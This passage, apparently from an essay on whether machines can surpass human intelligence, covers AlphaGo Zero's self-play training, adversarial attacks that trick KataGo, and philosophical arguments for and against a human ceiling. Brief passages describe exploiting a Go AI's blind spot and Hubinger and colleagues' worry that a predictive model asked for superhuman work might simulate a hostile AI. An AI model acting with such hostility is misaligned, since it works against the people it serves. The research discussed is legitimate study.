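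The numbers from the experiments are estimates, because nobody can search through every program. The experiments instead train neural networks of various sizes and use the best. One of the two estimation methods adds up how far the network's error at each point in training exceeded its final error. This is easy to calculate but not rigorous, and it typically gives a figure several times larger than the other method, which constructs an explicit code for the trained network. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the comparison between rules 15, 30 and 54 is more trustworthy than any single value.

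### Which premise the theorems support

The ceiling claim assumes that whatever a machine does comes from what its makers put in, and that nothing can yield more than went in. The theorems mainly bear on the second assumption.

| Result | What can't increase | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing inequality | Information about some fact W | The machine gets no further data that depend on W |
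| Bound on Kolmogorov complexity | Length of the shortest description | No random source or new data; the output is one that somebody has specified |
| Levin's conservation law | Information shared with another string | The machine uses only computation and chance |
| No free lunch | Average success at search | Every possible problem is equally likely |

The first three theorems make the second premise precise and true if "more" means more Shannon or Kolmogorov information. They don't support it if "more" means more skill, because a player can go from knowing the rules of chess to playing it well without gaining any such information. The no-free-lunch theorem supports the second premise for skill at search, but only under an assumption about problems that doesn't hold in the real world.

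None of these results supports the first premise. The proofs are the same whether a machine's data came from a person, a telescope or the machine's own experiments. Dembski and Marks come closest, because they insist that somebody or something must supply the information behind a successful search. To reach the ceiling claim, a defender would also have to show that only people can supply it.

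## Programs that taught themselves Go and chess, 2016–2025

Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against itself, but it judged positions by a list of features he had written. Nobody managed to write a good enough list for Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that programs had to learn from game records or self-play. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, used both. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used only self-play and became much stronger.

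### Starting from human games

AlphaGo had two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, using millions of examples according to Scientific American. It then improved this network by reinforcement learning and trained the value network on games the policy network had played against itself. During a game, both networks guided a tree search, which explored possible continuations.

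AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In one game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

*If Anyone Builds It* cites AlphaGo as evidence that a program trained on human data can surpass humans. AlphaGo is weak evidence about imitation, because it also learned from self-play. The contribution of self-play is easier to see in AlphaGo Zero.

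### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It has a single network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's parameters start out random, so at first its outputs are useless. Training then repeats five steps:

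1. The network proposes moves for the current position and estimates who will win.
2. The program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a position the search hasn't reached before, gets the network's value for it, and uses this to update the average value of every move along the way.
3. The share of simulations that began with each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. The program chooses its move from these and does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
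4. The rules determine the winner, and the program records the result, z, as +1 or −1 for each side.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and the new network goes back to step 1.

At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that the network gave a high probability or that the search has tried few times.

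Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. A has P = 0.6 and an average value of 0.1, while B has P = 0.1 and an average value of 0.3. A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.35, so the search tries B next, although the network gave A a higher probability. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, its new probability is 0.75, and training raises the network's probability for B from 0.1 towards 0.75.

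The quantity that training tries to reduce is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term is large when the network is wrong about the winner. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when p equals π.

### Why one round can improve on the last

The search usually chooses much better moves than the network does alone. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Training teaches the network to immediately propose moves that it previously needed a search to find. The next search then starts from better proposals and can find even better moves.

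As with Samuel's program, this would be circular if the network learned only from its own estimates, but the results of finished games correct them. If a network could learn every position perfectly, it would learn the game backwards from the end. With one move left, the search can find the result of each choice by applying the rules. Once the network has learned those positions, searching one move ahead gives the right result for positions two moves from the end, and so on. DeepMind stopped every game after 722 moves, so 722 rounds would be enough for perfect play in this ideal case.

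Go has far too many positions for this to work exactly. The real network has to generalise from positions it was trained on to similar ones, which it can misjudge, so a new network isn't guaranteed to be better. DeepMind therefore made each new version play 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to generate more training games only if it won over 55% of those matches. A later program, AlphaZero, improved without this test.

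### Results, and a comparison with imitation

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds a move. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started its training on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

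These scores alone don't show that human games hold a program back, because DeepMind had also made other changes, including two improvements designed by people. Silver and colleagues found that using a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

They also ran a fairer comparison, in which they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves in a separate set of games, while the self-taught network from the three-day run predicted 49.0%. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who won professional games. Its own data show the reverse, with an average squared error of 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-taught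 network.)

A network that predicted human moves perfectly would also reproduce human mistakes, so more accurate prediction needn't mean better play. Silver and colleagues write that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. The comparison supports this narrower form of the ceiling claim, which applies only to imitation. A program that starts from human games can still go far beyond the human level, as Master did.

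AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used almost identical settings for all three games and trained a separate network for each (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaZero then played a 100-game match against a leading program in each.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drew | Lost |
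|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | none | 40 |

Samuel attributed his program's wins to memory, accuracy and speed. That explanation fits AlphaZero's chess less well. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. But each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far more arithmetic, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so this comparison doesn't show that AlphaZero needed less computing power.

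### Where the skill came from

People supplied a good deal to AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into it: the rules, a method of scoring, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position, or swapping the colours, makes essentially no difference. (AlphaZero did not use the rotations and reflections.) The researchers also supplied the learning method, a network design based on image recognition, and the computers, but no strategy. They even let the program fill in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, although all previous programs had ruled this out.

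The result of each game gave the program at most 1 bit of information, so the 4.9 million games of the first run gave it at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. None of this information was about the world beyond Go, because every result followed from the rules, the program and some random numbers.

AlphaGo Zero gained the ability to use consequences of the rules by computing. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the first run involved roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, and a single machine playing at 0.4 seconds a move would have needed about twelve years. The rules determined who won each game regardless of the program's estimates, so the results tested those estimates and the process was not a closed loop.

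A defender of the ceiling claim can correctly say that, in the broad sense of "put in", people put in all this skill when they supplied the rules. But people had the same rules for thousands of years, and professionals who spent their lives working out what follows from them did not reach the level the program reached in days. If the skill was in the rules, people had put in more than they could get out themselves, and the claim no longer implies that human skill is an upper limit.

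AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves that professionals play in the corners, though it later played previously unknown variations more often. AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings. Since neither program was trained on human games, these sequences can't be mere custom. But AlphaGo Zero learned in a different order from people. It learned to play ladders, long chains of forced moves that beginners learn almost at once, only much later in training.

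### What players learned from the programs

Lee said AlphaGo's moves had made him question whether the moves he knew were right. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 to find out whether their play in general had changed. It scored each move with KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play. If KataGo gave its own choice a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97.

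The quality of play was fairly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart earlier from move sequences found in previous games. Before the new programs, the first new move in a game scored on average 0.61 points less than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, even though other moves had improved too.

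Shin and colleagues found that memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why human players improved. The quality of their moves rose even among the roughly 60% that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that players seem to decide better when they can observe a program's reasoning.

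KataGo is a slightly imperfect measure because it tends to favour players who have adopted the style of such programs. The study used it only for the first 60 moves and had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Still, a sharp rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain without the programs' influence. Shin and colleagues leave open whether trying new moves caused the improvement or only accompanied it.

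Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people particular chess ideas directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025). They looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that could be used to teach a weaker version of the network and that fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games. Then they found chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

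Four grandmasters tried to solve a set of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each set contained only 12 or 16 positions, so the last gain was a single extra position. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the improvement might come partly from getting used to this kind of puzzle, or from an easier second set.

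The individual positions are more persuasive. In one, AlphaZero's plan was to push a pawn near its own king to gain space, which a grandmaster called "not natural" even after seeing the point. A grandmaster didn't learn another idea, playing for space while behind in material, and found AlphaZero's move in an early example but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, that AlphaZero never acquired. In any case, grandmasters couldn't have learned chess from AlphaZero if it contained only what people already knew.

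### Losing to a trick

A program can achieve superhuman results against strong opponents and still have basic weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo. This program lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it, while KataGo fails to detect the danger. The attack works even when KataGo searches 10 million positions for each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

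KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers retrained the attacker, which then won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. Another attacker won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions a move. The inner groups in these attacks took various shapes, but a human could easily handle them all.

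The likely cause is that self-play teaches a program about positions its own play tends to reach. If neither side ever builds such a ring, the network isn't trained to evaluate one. DeepMind added random noise to AlphaGo Zero's choices to expose it to more varied positions, but there are far too many positions for noise to cover. More search doesn't necessarily help either, because the search relies on the same mistaken estimates.

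This weakness doesn't restore the ceiling claim, because KataGo still plays far better than people in ordinary games, and people needed another program to discover the attack. But it does complicate the meaning of "exceed", since a program can beat the best human player in a normal match and still judge certain positions worse than an average club player does.

### What makes games easier

Silver and colleagues write that their approach applies most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have exact rules, which AlphaGo Zero used to score finished games and to work out, during each search, what position a move would lead to. A chemist planning a reaction has no equally reliable way to predict the result. A program that searches using an imperfect model may find a plan that seems to work only because the model is wrong.

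A program can also play millions of games in a few days, whereas testing a new drug on patients can take years, and failed attempts may hurt them. Self-play is harder to apply to language models partly because people can disagree indefinitely about whether an essay or an economic policy is good, while a game of Go always has a definite winner.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. A program can often propose candidates quickly in these fields, but how much it learns from them depends on how quickly and accurately someone can test them.

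## Arguments that no machine can pass the human level, 2010–2026

Landgrebe and Smith accept everything AlphaGo Zero did but still hold that machines will never match people in general. They call AlphaGo's play "a stunning achievement" and agree that machine learning can outperform humans in confined settings where rules determine everything. They deny that it can do so in the open world, for a reason unrelated to what people put into a machine. Other writers have given different reasons that don't depend on what is put in either, so refuting the ceiling claim doesn't settle whether machines can exceed human intelligence.

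### Modelling the brain

Landgrebe and Smith published their book in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. They use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes with the world people live in about as well as people do. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

1. Building an AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
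2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So an AGI is impossible.

The behaviour of a complex system, in their sense, depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. Turbulence is one of the simplest examples. They think even an approximate model must fail, because its results will diverge exponentially from reality. They conclude that nobody will ever build a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

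When they compare this to perpetual motion, they mostly mean that mathematics rules it out, not that intelligence is conserved like energy. They distinguish this kind of impossibility from things that are impossible with today's technology and things that would break a law of physics. One of their examples is the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, someone could write another program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about it.

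Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind for step 4. He thinks they show at most that no known mathematical method can model a complex system, whereas they need to show that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that a new method would take a greater revolution than the invention of calculus, and that Feynman and Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

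Rapaport seems right about this. Physicists can state the law that a perpetual-motion machine would break, but nobody has stated a law of mathematics that a model of the brain would break. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, step 4 is false as a claim about what is possible in principle, though simulating a brain might take more computing power and more detailed measurements than anyone could ever obtain.

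Rapaport also asks why an AGI would need a model that predicts behaviour, as step 3 requires. It is easy to program a computer to repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), even though nobody can predict the 50th number from a starting number known to only nine decimal places. If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000000001, the gap between them roughly doubles with each step, and after about 35 steps the numbers in one run no longer track those in the other. Both runs still show the same general pattern of jumps.

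Similarly, an intelligent machine has to behave sensibly, but it doesn't have to do exactly what a particular person would. A brain is much harder because nobody knows its rule, but the example shows that an unpredictable system can be easy to build.

Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that people also act on incomplete models of the world. He suspects that an incomplete model may even be necessary, since a mind that took account of everything would have too much to consider before it could act.

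### Whether aircraft needed a model of birds

The argument depends mostly on step 2, because if an AGI can be built without emulating the brain, it doesn't matter whether anyone can model the brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that we still don't understand feathers, "but we can fly".

The Wright brothers learned from birds, but they had no mathematical model of one. Wilbur Wright thought that buzzards kept their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built a glider with wings that twisted. They tested small model wings in a wind tunnel, measured the lift and drag, and chose the shapes that did well. They needed to know something about air and wings, but very little about muscles or nerves.

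Aircraft fly faster than any bird and carry far more, but none can land on a twig, feed itself and reproduce. Whether engineers have matched birds therefore depends on whether the standard is flying or everything a bird does. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of an AGI doesn't require a machine to do everything a human body does, so they need a separate argument that coping with the world takes something only a brain, or a copy of one, can have.

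They say they have considered the alternatives and rejected them. But evolution is an awkward case for them because it produced brains without a model of anything. Recent AI has also developed more by trial and error than from theory. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this work as "alchemical" experimentation that has produced extraordinary capabilities without the scientific understanding that usually comes before reliable technology.

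Landgrebe and Smith's predictions are easiest to check in the case of conversation. They consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they held that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In 2022 Smith told the University at Buffalo that the embarrassing errors of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, made its successes look like "clever parlor tricks". Later models hold long conversations on most subjects, and nobody had to model a brain to build them. These models still make mistakes, which Landgrebe and Smith could take as support, but people misunderstand each other too, so mistakes alone don't put a machine below the human level.

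Rapaport compares the argument to a claim that the Moon can be reached only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Only the second part is true. He doesn't show that anyone has a way to build a machine with human-level intelligence, and he doesn't think language models like ChatGPT will be enough by themselves.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

One way around step 2 is to train a machine on examples of what people do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that this is infeasible. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so their argument doesn't depend on the brain doing something that can't be computed.

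They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, which covers the behaviours people may show in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

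probability of human-like behaviour ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and people might show any of eight in a given situation. A program choosing at random would then pick one of those eight 0.78% of the time. If n is 1,000 and the required margin over chance is 1/n, Dr Ingenia's program passes if it picks one of them 0.88% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

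Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no method can do this in a realistic amount of time once situations become complex. They rely on a result that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 about a different problem. In that problem, you receive a supply of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and you must decide whether a short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You are promised that one of the two is true.

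This is hard, as a cipher shows. If a short secret key determines all the answers, a short program that contains the key gets every one right, but the answers look random to anyone without the key. Hirahara showed that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast method, although nobody has proved it.

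The proof about Dr Ingenia then goes as follows:

1. Suppose she has a fast learning method, M.
2. Give M the yes-or-no questions as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours".
3. Test the program that M produces on new questions. Do this several times and keep the best program.
4. If this program beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, no short program is any good.
5. So M would quickly solve Hirahara's problem, which contradicts his result.

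Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", however human they seem. They extend this conclusion to substantial parts of cognition, such as language and perception.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to the second step. Van Rooij and her colleagues informally describe D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, including one based on a cipher. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that learns human behaviour well but fails on ciphers, and such a method would do everything Dr Ingenia wants.

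To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the task of classifying images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn this task, which neural networks learned in 2012. It would also rule out learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof does establish something computer scientists already knew, that no method can quickly learn every pattern a short program could produce.

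Van Rooij and her colleagues might answer that human behaviour includes using ciphers, since a person can carry out almost any procedure. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this with pen and paper. If the examples include their working, the procedure may be much easier for a machine to learn. If the examples leave out a secret key, nobody can learn to predict the result, but we can conclude little about human intelligence from that.

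Children are another difficulty for the proof. They learn human-like behaviour partly from examples, so a proof that covered every way of learning from the actual distribution of human behaviour would seem to cover them too. The natural explanation for their success is that evolution gave them helpful tendencies to start with. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about machines. Every learning method has tendencies, called inductive biases, and can learn a task quickly if they suit it. He claims only that nobody has proved it impossible to find suitable biases for general intelligence, not that anyone will find them.

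Even a correct proof would be a limited argument against superhuman machines. Dr Ingenia is trying to match human behaviour, and a machine can surpass people without resembling them, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

### A limit with exceptions for speed and memory

Deutsch thinks AGI is possible but denies that it could be beyond us in any deep sense. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, there is no higher level of understanding for a machine to reach, just as no computer can calculate something that a universal computer with enough time and storage cannot. A machine might think faster than a person or hold more in memory, but people can make up for such differences with time and tools.

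This concession covers nearly everything that matters in practice. A machine that thought like a capable scientist but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and a century's in under an hour. People could in principle follow its reasoning, but by the time they had checked the first day's work, it would have had time for many thousands of years more. Wiener worried about the same delay in 1960. Whether such a machine counts as more intelligent depends partly on the definition, and Chalmers would say no because he doesn't count speed alone.

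The argument for universality also has a gap, because people's ability to follow any program doesn't show that they can understand any explanation. A patient clerk could carry out by hand a program that found a new theory of physics, but might understand nothing about the theory. Deutsch doesn't think understanding is just following rules, and his main further reason for his view is that a world containing things people could never understand would be, for us, no different from a world with magic in it. This may be a good reason to keep looking for explanations, but it's weak evidence that a human mind can understand all of them.

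Even if Deutsch is right about universality, machines could still outdo every living person at every intellectual task. His limit is like the limit on what a person could compute with unlimited time and paper, which no digital computer can exceed.

### Whether there is one scale to be ahead on

Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 *Wired* essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do. Kelly expects many kinds of artificial mind, each good at some things and poor at others.

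He is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but that doesn't support a human ceiling. If "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, neither does "no machine can be smarter than humans". We can still compare a machine with people one ability at a time, as Chalmers suggests, and we can say that it exceeds someone overall if it is at least as good at everything and better at something.

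Kelly's view does make this kind of overall superiority look less likely to arise by accident. If there were 20 independent abilities and the machine had an even chance of beating humans on each, it would beat them on all 20 only about once in a million cases. But abilities aren't independent, since a machine that gets better at reading, for example, can usually learn more about medicine and law. Developers also work on whatever their machines do badly, whereas squirrels evolved without anyone working on their weaknesses.

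A 2026 article in The Conversation argues that comparing machines with individual people is a "category error" because human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists depend on shared methods and institutions, language took thousands of years of cooperation to develop, and diverse groups that communicate well can outperform their best members. The article argues that AI systems, by contrast, work in isolation and learn from a narrow sample of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten of more than 7,000 languages.

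The facts about groups are important, and they raise the standard that machines must meet. But no individual chemist can match all other chemists combined either, and people don't usually conclude that comparing chemists is a mistake.

Machines can also form groups. Developers already run many copies of a model that divide up work and exchange messages. When one copy learns something through training, developers can copy its new parameters to the rest. A human expert can't pass on thirty years' experience this way. But the copies may all make the same mistakes, and a group's advantage depends partly on its members making different ones.

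The article adds that machines have no bodies or emotions and don't share in human moral life. This could matter a great deal for a nurse or a friend. It seems to matter less for proving a theorem, and machines have already produced new results in mathematics. So the argument better supports the claim that a machine wouldn't be human than the claim that it would be worse at a specified task.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

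The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks machines lack tacit knowledge, the kind people have but can't put into words. He divides it into common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feeling and perception, practical skills, and culture, according to Rambler's *Раскрыта черта ИИ, которая не даст ему сравняться с человеческим разумом*, a Russian news report on his book about what he sees as Turing's mistakes.

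He argues that a computer can use only data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it can process. In his view, nobody can encode tacit knowledge without losing its meaning, because nobody knows how the body stores it or what to measure. He says language models handle words, which are only symbols for meanings. He therefore thinks larger models will not reach human-level intelligence.

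Samuel had this problem with the checkers masters he consulted, but AlphaGo Zero avoided it by learning to judge positions from its own games. Similarly, a neural network can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs, even though nobody can say exactly how they recognise a friend's face.

In these cases nobody had to encode the knowledge. The network needed only data that depended on the knowledge, such as the name under a photograph, or a test that rewarded it, such as the result of a game. Denning's first premise is true of data, but his conclusion follows only if it is also true of skill.

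Denning seems to accept that machines can acquire tacit knowledge. Rambler reports that he expects neural networks to develop a form of it that people won't be able to understand. He thinks networks of machines will fall short of general human intelligence but could still cause serious problems. He also thinks it may be impossible to keep them reliably aligned with human intentions, because people and machines can't read each other's tacit knowledge. This is a reason to expect machine intelligence to be strange, but it doesn't establish that machines will be less capable than people.

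Some tacit knowledge may leave very little trace in any data. A film of someone riding a bicycle doesn't record the pressure on their hands or their sense of balance. But a robot with suitable sensors could collect its own data and practise until it could ride. It's less clear what would count as practice for understanding grief. Denning's argument is therefore strongest where the knowledge depends on having a human body and life, and where nobody can test from the outside whether a machine has it.

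### Reasons to expect machines to go further

Even if every argument for a human limit fails, machines might not pass the human level. The best-known argument that they will is I. J. Good's, from 1965. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass everyone at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people could. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

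Good assumes that each machine can improve on itself by a worthwhile amount. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, on some suitable measure, capability after 50 generations is about 117 times the original. If instead the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. Turing's atomic pile has the same two outcomes, and Good had no evidence about which to expect.

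Good's argument also begins with a machine that is already beyond the human level. Chalmers tried to fill in the earlier steps in 2010. He argued that there will be human-level AI, partly because engineers should in time be able to do what evolution did. He then argued that if there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human:

1. If people produce AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
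2. If they have an extendible method, they will be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI that exceeds the human level.

Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The first step is the most open to doubt, since the only method that works might be one that isn't extendible, such as copying the brain. The third could also fail if the method stopped improving at roughly the human level. But Chalmers needs only one method that continues past that level, so anyone who says that no machine can exceed humans has to rule out every method.

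Chalmers's argument that slightly superhuman machines would lead to vastly superhuman ones also assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Landgrebe and Smith list several doubts about this from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who expects human-level AI within decades but no runaway improvement. Walsh suggests that returns may diminish, that intelligence may have limits, and that a learning program that reaches the human level wouldn't necessarily improve itself. These are reasons to doubt an explosion, but even in the example where the gains keep halving, machines that start at the human level end up 21% above it.

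Kelly asks why we should think the limit of intelligence lies far above us. One answer is that several limits on the human brain come from biology and have no obvious connection with intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which our ancestors had to get from food. Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at billions of cycles a second. Fast nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time a signal in optical fibre covers about 300 kilometres, so the parts of a warehouse-sized machine can communicate faster than the two sides of a brain.

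A brain that evolved under these restrictions is very unlikely to be the best possible one. But size and speed don't produce intelligence by themselves. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and a fast processor running a bad chess program makes the same bad moves in less time. The comparison is therefore most useful for a machine that already thinks about as well as a person. Its makers could run it faster, give it more memory or make thousands of copies without understanding intelligence any better than they did when they built it.

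## Models trained on human text, 2023–2025

AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without copying them, but language models learn mostly from training data written by people. The most plausible modern form of the ceiling claim is therefore that a model trained to imitate people can at best match them.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that people can generate new knowledge through experience but models trained on human text and images still can't (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, propose learning from experience as the next phase of AI (Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025).

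### A limit at the "max human" level

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give a careful version of the argument with a much higher limit. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A user gets work out of the model by supplying the beginning of a document. For example, given a description of a researcher starting a project, the model predicts what she reports a year later.

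Hubinger and colleagues think that asking a predictive model for work is safe only while a person is the most likely author. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess would most likely have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a program. Similarly, a model asked for work far beyond human ability will tend to predict what an AI would write, and they fear that this AI might be hostile. They therefore propose asking only for work that people could do. Their limit, "max human", covers any task that a group of highly capable people could finish under perfect conditions in, say, five years.

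So the limit is a safety precaution and does not follow from the nature of prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect later models to have abilities beyond the limit, which they say their method could not safely elicit. Even a model within the limit could exceed every individual, because no individual can do everything that a highly capable group can do in five years.

They also mention a limit that does come from prediction. If something could never have left a trace in the training data, the model has no way to learn it. This follows from the data processing inequality and applies equally to a person who only reads.

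### Predicting and writing

The usual reply to the imitation argument is that models are pretrained to predict text, which can be harder than writing it.

Suppose a medical paper says that a drug lowered patients' blood pressure by 12 points. The researchers had to measure this before they could write it. A model that predicts the number from the description of the trial must know something about the drug that the researchers didn't know when they began. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay about successors to OpenAI's GPT models, points out that people wouldn't have needed to run such experiments if they could predict the results. The essay's own example is chess. If the training text includes games that the program Stockfish played against itself, a model needs to play about as well as Stockfish to predict the moves, even though a person typed them in.

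The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives more examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Finding the factors of a large number is much harder than multiplying them to produce it. People may spend hours writing a passage that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation for each word. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. An actress who could predict exactly which mistakes you were about to make, and then make them on stage, wouldn't be as error-prone as you.

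Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human. Several commenters on his post accept that the training target keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but think the comparison is misleading. One objects that being a human also rewards improvement beyond the human level, since more intelligent people do better at it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people predict their next sensory input in the same sense that an AI predicts the next piece of text. If that is right, we can infer little from the name of the task about how well a person or machine will do it.

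### What training achieves

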